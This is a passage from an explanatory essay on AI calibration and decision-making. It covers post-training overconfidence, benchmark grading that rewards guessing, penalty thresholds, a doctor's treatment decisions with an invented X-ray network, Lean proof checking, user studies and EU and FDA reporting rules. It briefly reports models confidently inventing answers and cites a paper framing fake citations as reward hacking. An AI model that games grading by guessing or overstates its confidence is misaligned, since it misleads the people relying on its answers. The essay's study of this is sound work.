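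Post-training can make a language model's probabilities a less accurate guide to how often its answers are right. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) shows that the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but matched less well after post-training.

A small calculation shows how rewards can do this. On some type of question, let answer A be right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, with nothing in the question to show which. A calibrated model chooses A with probability 0.6. If it earns one point for each right answer and chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

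0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward always choosing A. Its token probability for A approaches 100% and repeated tries always agree, but A is still right only 60% of the time.

Newer work reports the same tendency. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites two studies from 2025 and 2026 to show that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. Michael and colleagues suggest another cause, that human raters may prefer replies that sound sure.

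Reasoning models typically go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, yet in the lifespan test their stated confidence was much better calibrated than that of chat models. The two kinds of model differ in other ways, so the test can't show that this training helped. It does show that a poor match between token probabilities and accuracy needn't carry over to the confidence a model states. Losing the match with the training text can also be an improvement, as when a model learns to answer "I don't know" where the text would have supplied a guess.

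### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because some facts have no pattern to learn. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a calibrated pretrained model will invent answers about such facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

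Post-training could make the model answer "I don't know" when asked about these facts. According to the other part of the argument, this often fails because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, so they end up favoring models that guess.

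According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on the short factual questions mentioned earlier. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. A doctor who chose between them by accuracy would therefore pick the model whose answers are much more often false.

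They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its probability of being right is above t, a wrong answer has to cost

t / (1 − t)

points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. At 80% an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and one of 90% a penalty of 9.

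They tried this on the same four models as before. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the answer was more than 75% likely to be right. These models, from late 2025, were overconfident on such questions even when told that wrong answers would be penalized. Stating the rule helped somewhat. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't.

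The experiment shows that the consistency check, which lowers accuracy under ordinary grading, raises the score when the question states the penalty. It doesn't show that accuracy grading caused the overconfidence, as the theory claims. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but has no experiment to separate their effects. It proposes comparing questions about obscure real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve the facts in both cases, so a difference in its behavior would have to come from something other than missing knowledge.

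Some evidence suggests that changing how models are rewarded changes how they answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit in training for answering "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that invented answers are avoidable because a model can abstain, even when nobody could answer the question.

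But a penalty works only if the model's confidence is lower on doubtful answers. It does not lead a model to withhold errors that it makes consistently and with high confidence, and experiments by Yax and colleagues suggest that, on unfamiliar topics, these are the errors that training is least able to flag. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask real questions, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

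The doctor would still learn more from penalized scores than from accuracy. A positive score with a penalty of 9 means more than 90% of the answers the model chose to give were right. She would then need to know whether the benchmark contained questions like hers about heparin.

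## Reporting and acting on the estimate

To decide what to do about a "yes" from the invented network, the doctor needs to consider both the 29% probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose for now that she can only treat the patient for a collapsed lung or send her home. Treating a patient without a collapsed lung would put her through a needless procedure, while sending home a patient who has one could put her life at risk.

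### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that the lung has collapsed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Any unit will do if both costs use it, and each cost is the extra harm compared with the right decision for that patient. Treating then costs (1 − p)F on average, and not treating costs pM. Treating is better if pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which is the case when

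p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. In the table, a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 4.

| Figure the doctor uses for a "yes" (invented) | Probability | Average cost of treating | Average cost of not treating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "yes" answers in the original test | 65% | 0.35 | 2.62 | Treat |
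| "Yes" answers without a drain | 29% | 0.71 | 1.17 | Treat |
| "Yes" answers at the screening clinic | 15% | 0.85 | 0.59 | Don't treat |
| Validation accuracy | 94% | 0.06 | 3.76 | Treat |

A doctor who took the 94% accuracy as the chance that a "yes" is correct would treat every patient with a "yes", including those at the screening clinic. She would hold back only if she thought a false alarm was at least about 16 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, treating all 580 patients with a "yes" at the clinic would do 495 units of harm, one for each false alarm, while treating none would do 4 × 85 = 340.

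Whether the network is useful to her also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. For patients without a drain, treating after a "yes" is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm (450 / 185). If a miss is more than 74 times as harmful (8,550 / 115), she should treat even after a "no". Outside the range from 2.4 to 74, the network's output would not change her decision.

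The network gives whichever answer, "yes" or "no", has the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 if the scores are calibrated. That threshold is best only when both mistakes are equally bad. If her threshold is 0.2, she should also act on a "no" when the calibrated probability of a collapsed lung is, say, 30%.

A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. The low end of the 95% interval for a "yes" without a drain is 26%, which is above the 20% threshold, so a larger test set would be unlikely to change her mind. For patients with both a bedside X-ray and a recent biopsy, the interval starts at 14%, so more information could change the decision, and the quickest way to get it is to examine the patient.

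### Checking the answer itself

The doctor can also order a CT scan before deciding whether to treat a patient or send them home. If the scan is always right, it avoids the expected loss of the better of those two choices. For her patient without a drain, that loss is 0.71, so the scan is worthwhile if it is less than 0.71 times as bad as a needless treatment. Suppose it is 0.1 times as bad. Then she should scan this patient, and also anyone with a "yes" at the screening clinic, where the expected loss is 0.59. A patient without a drain who gets a "no" has a 1.3% chance of a collapsed lung, so the expected loss from sending them home is 0.05 and the scan isn't worthwhile.

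If the doctor took the 94% accuracy as the probability that a "yes" is correct, she would put the expected loss from treating after a "yes" at 0.06. She would therefore skip the scan and treat patients she shouldn't.

Suppose an ultrasound scan finds 90% of collapsed lungs and clears 99% of healthy ones, and its errors are unrelated to the network's. A positive scan multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. If the network says "yes" for a patient without a drain, a positive scan raises the odds from 0.41 to 37, a probability of 97%. A negative scan lowers the probability to about 4%. The scan would add less information if it tended to fail on the same patients as the network.

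The same applies to an answer from a language model. Asking a second model which drug reverses heparin is a weak check, because models often share mistakes. The doctor can look the drug up in the hospital's prescribing guide in a minute. A programmer can run a program that a model wrote, although passing ten test cases shows only that it works on those ten. If a model gives two factors of a large number, anyone can check the answer completely by multiplying them.

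Mathematical proofs can be checked in a similar way. In a formal language such as Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. In the 1990s, Paul Erdős asked whether, for certain sets of whole numbers, every large enough number is a sum of their powers, with each power used at most once. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, answered the question with a Lean proof. Because Lean accepted the proof, it would be just as good even if Aristotle failed on 99 of every 100 problems.

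But Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. The statement Aristotle proved allows the number 1 in the sums, since any number to the power zero is 1. Mathematicians soon pointed out that Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder version in 1996 that excludes the 1, which the proof didn't settle. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

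### How people respond to AI answers

Few users calculate a threshold before deciding whether to believe an answer. An AI answer can also make people much less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

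In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of questions answered correctly from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 in one experiment that measured it on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. At those rates, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first experiment with these payments, people with the AI declined 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which implies an average loss of about 6 cents a question. People without it declined 21%, got 33% right and lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have done better to decline every question. Reminding people of the payments before each question helped a little. In the experiment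 with reminders, payments raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8% among people with the AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it.

The AI was wrong by design, so these experiments don't show that AI advice makes people less accurate in general. If a model is usually right, copying its answer is often sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. But a user of a model with 94% accuracy will still meet questions it can't answer, and the participants were bad at spotting such questions.

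AI advice can also raise people's confidence in tasks that weren't designed to make the AI fail. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 300 people wrote event plans, and those randomly assigned AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

Readers can't reliably tell from a language model's explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read language models' answers and estimate how likely each was to be right. The models' own token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling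 right answers from wrong ones.

Readers' estimates improved when the wording matched the model's token probabilities, for example when a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants probably knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, whereas a doctor who sees "I am not sure" can look the answer up.

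Steyvers and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so people may overestimate the models' accuracy less on ordinary questions.

Showing people a score can help or harm them, depending on its calibration. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that people were more likely to accept AI recommendations given with high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong. Low or badly calibrated confidence led people to reject some correct ones. The 184 participants were solving logic puzzles, and doctors may behave differently. Still, a hospital should correct the invented network's scores before showing them to anyone, because doctors would probably accept false alarms scored at 0.97 that they would question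 if the score were 0.65.

### What developers should report

A doctor can make these calculations only if the developers publish more than the accuracy. The most useful item is the four-cell table of counts, from which the doctor can calculate the predictive value of each answer. A hospital also needs to know where the labels came from, whom the developers tested and when, and how well the network performed on different kinds of patients.

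In the European Union, the AI Act will require some of this for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The developer must supply instructions for use to whoever deploys the system, such as a hospital. The Act's *Article 13* sets out what the instructions must contain, and *Article 15* requires them to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. The table compares these rules with what a hospital would want.

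| Useful item | What a hospital can do with it | Closest requirement in Articles 13 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels and results of any audit | Judge what counted as a right answer | Relevant information about the test data, "when appropriate" |
| Counts of right and wrong answers, separately for "yes" and "no" | Calculate how often each answer is right | Level of accuracy and its metrics |
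| Base rate in the test set | Recalculate for its own patients | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy |
| Results for different kinds of patient, with intervals | Use the figure for patients like the one being treated | Performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate" |
| Reliability diagram, with the number of cases in each bin | Check what a score of 0.97 is worth | Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" |
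| Error-coverage curve | Decide how many cases to send to a radiologist | No specific requirement |
| Dates, places, machines and patients in the test | Check whether its own cases are similar | Relevant information about the test data, "when appropriate" |

Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act specifies a metric. A developer who declares "94% accuracy" has given a level and a metric, as Article 15 requires. That alone should not satisfy Article 13, which also requires systems to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital could argue that it can't interpret a "yes" without knowing how often a "yes" is right. But the Act doesn't explicitly require that number, and much will depend on technical standards that are overdue.

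The EU postponed the rules partly because these standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed directly in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so the later date would apply to the X-ray network. If a model of a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the developer can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change. The EU also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equal protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, possibly including Articles 13 and 15.

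The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant groups similarly, for example by race, sex and age. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the information supplied to users should cover the development data, performance data and metrics, and all known limitations. It should also include metrics or a visualization that put the output in context, which could be a reliability diagram or a predictive value. The draft suggests summarizing this information in a "model card" and includes an example. These recommendations are closer to what the doctor needs than a requirement to declare accuracy, but developers won't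 have to follow them even when the guidance is final.

The FDA had still not finalized the guidance in October 2026. Finishing it and drafting guidance on generative AI, which writes free text or makes images, are among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began that month, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

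A hospital doesn't have to wait for either set of rules. Before buying the network, it can ask the developers for the counts of right and wrong answers, split by whether the patient already had a chest drain.
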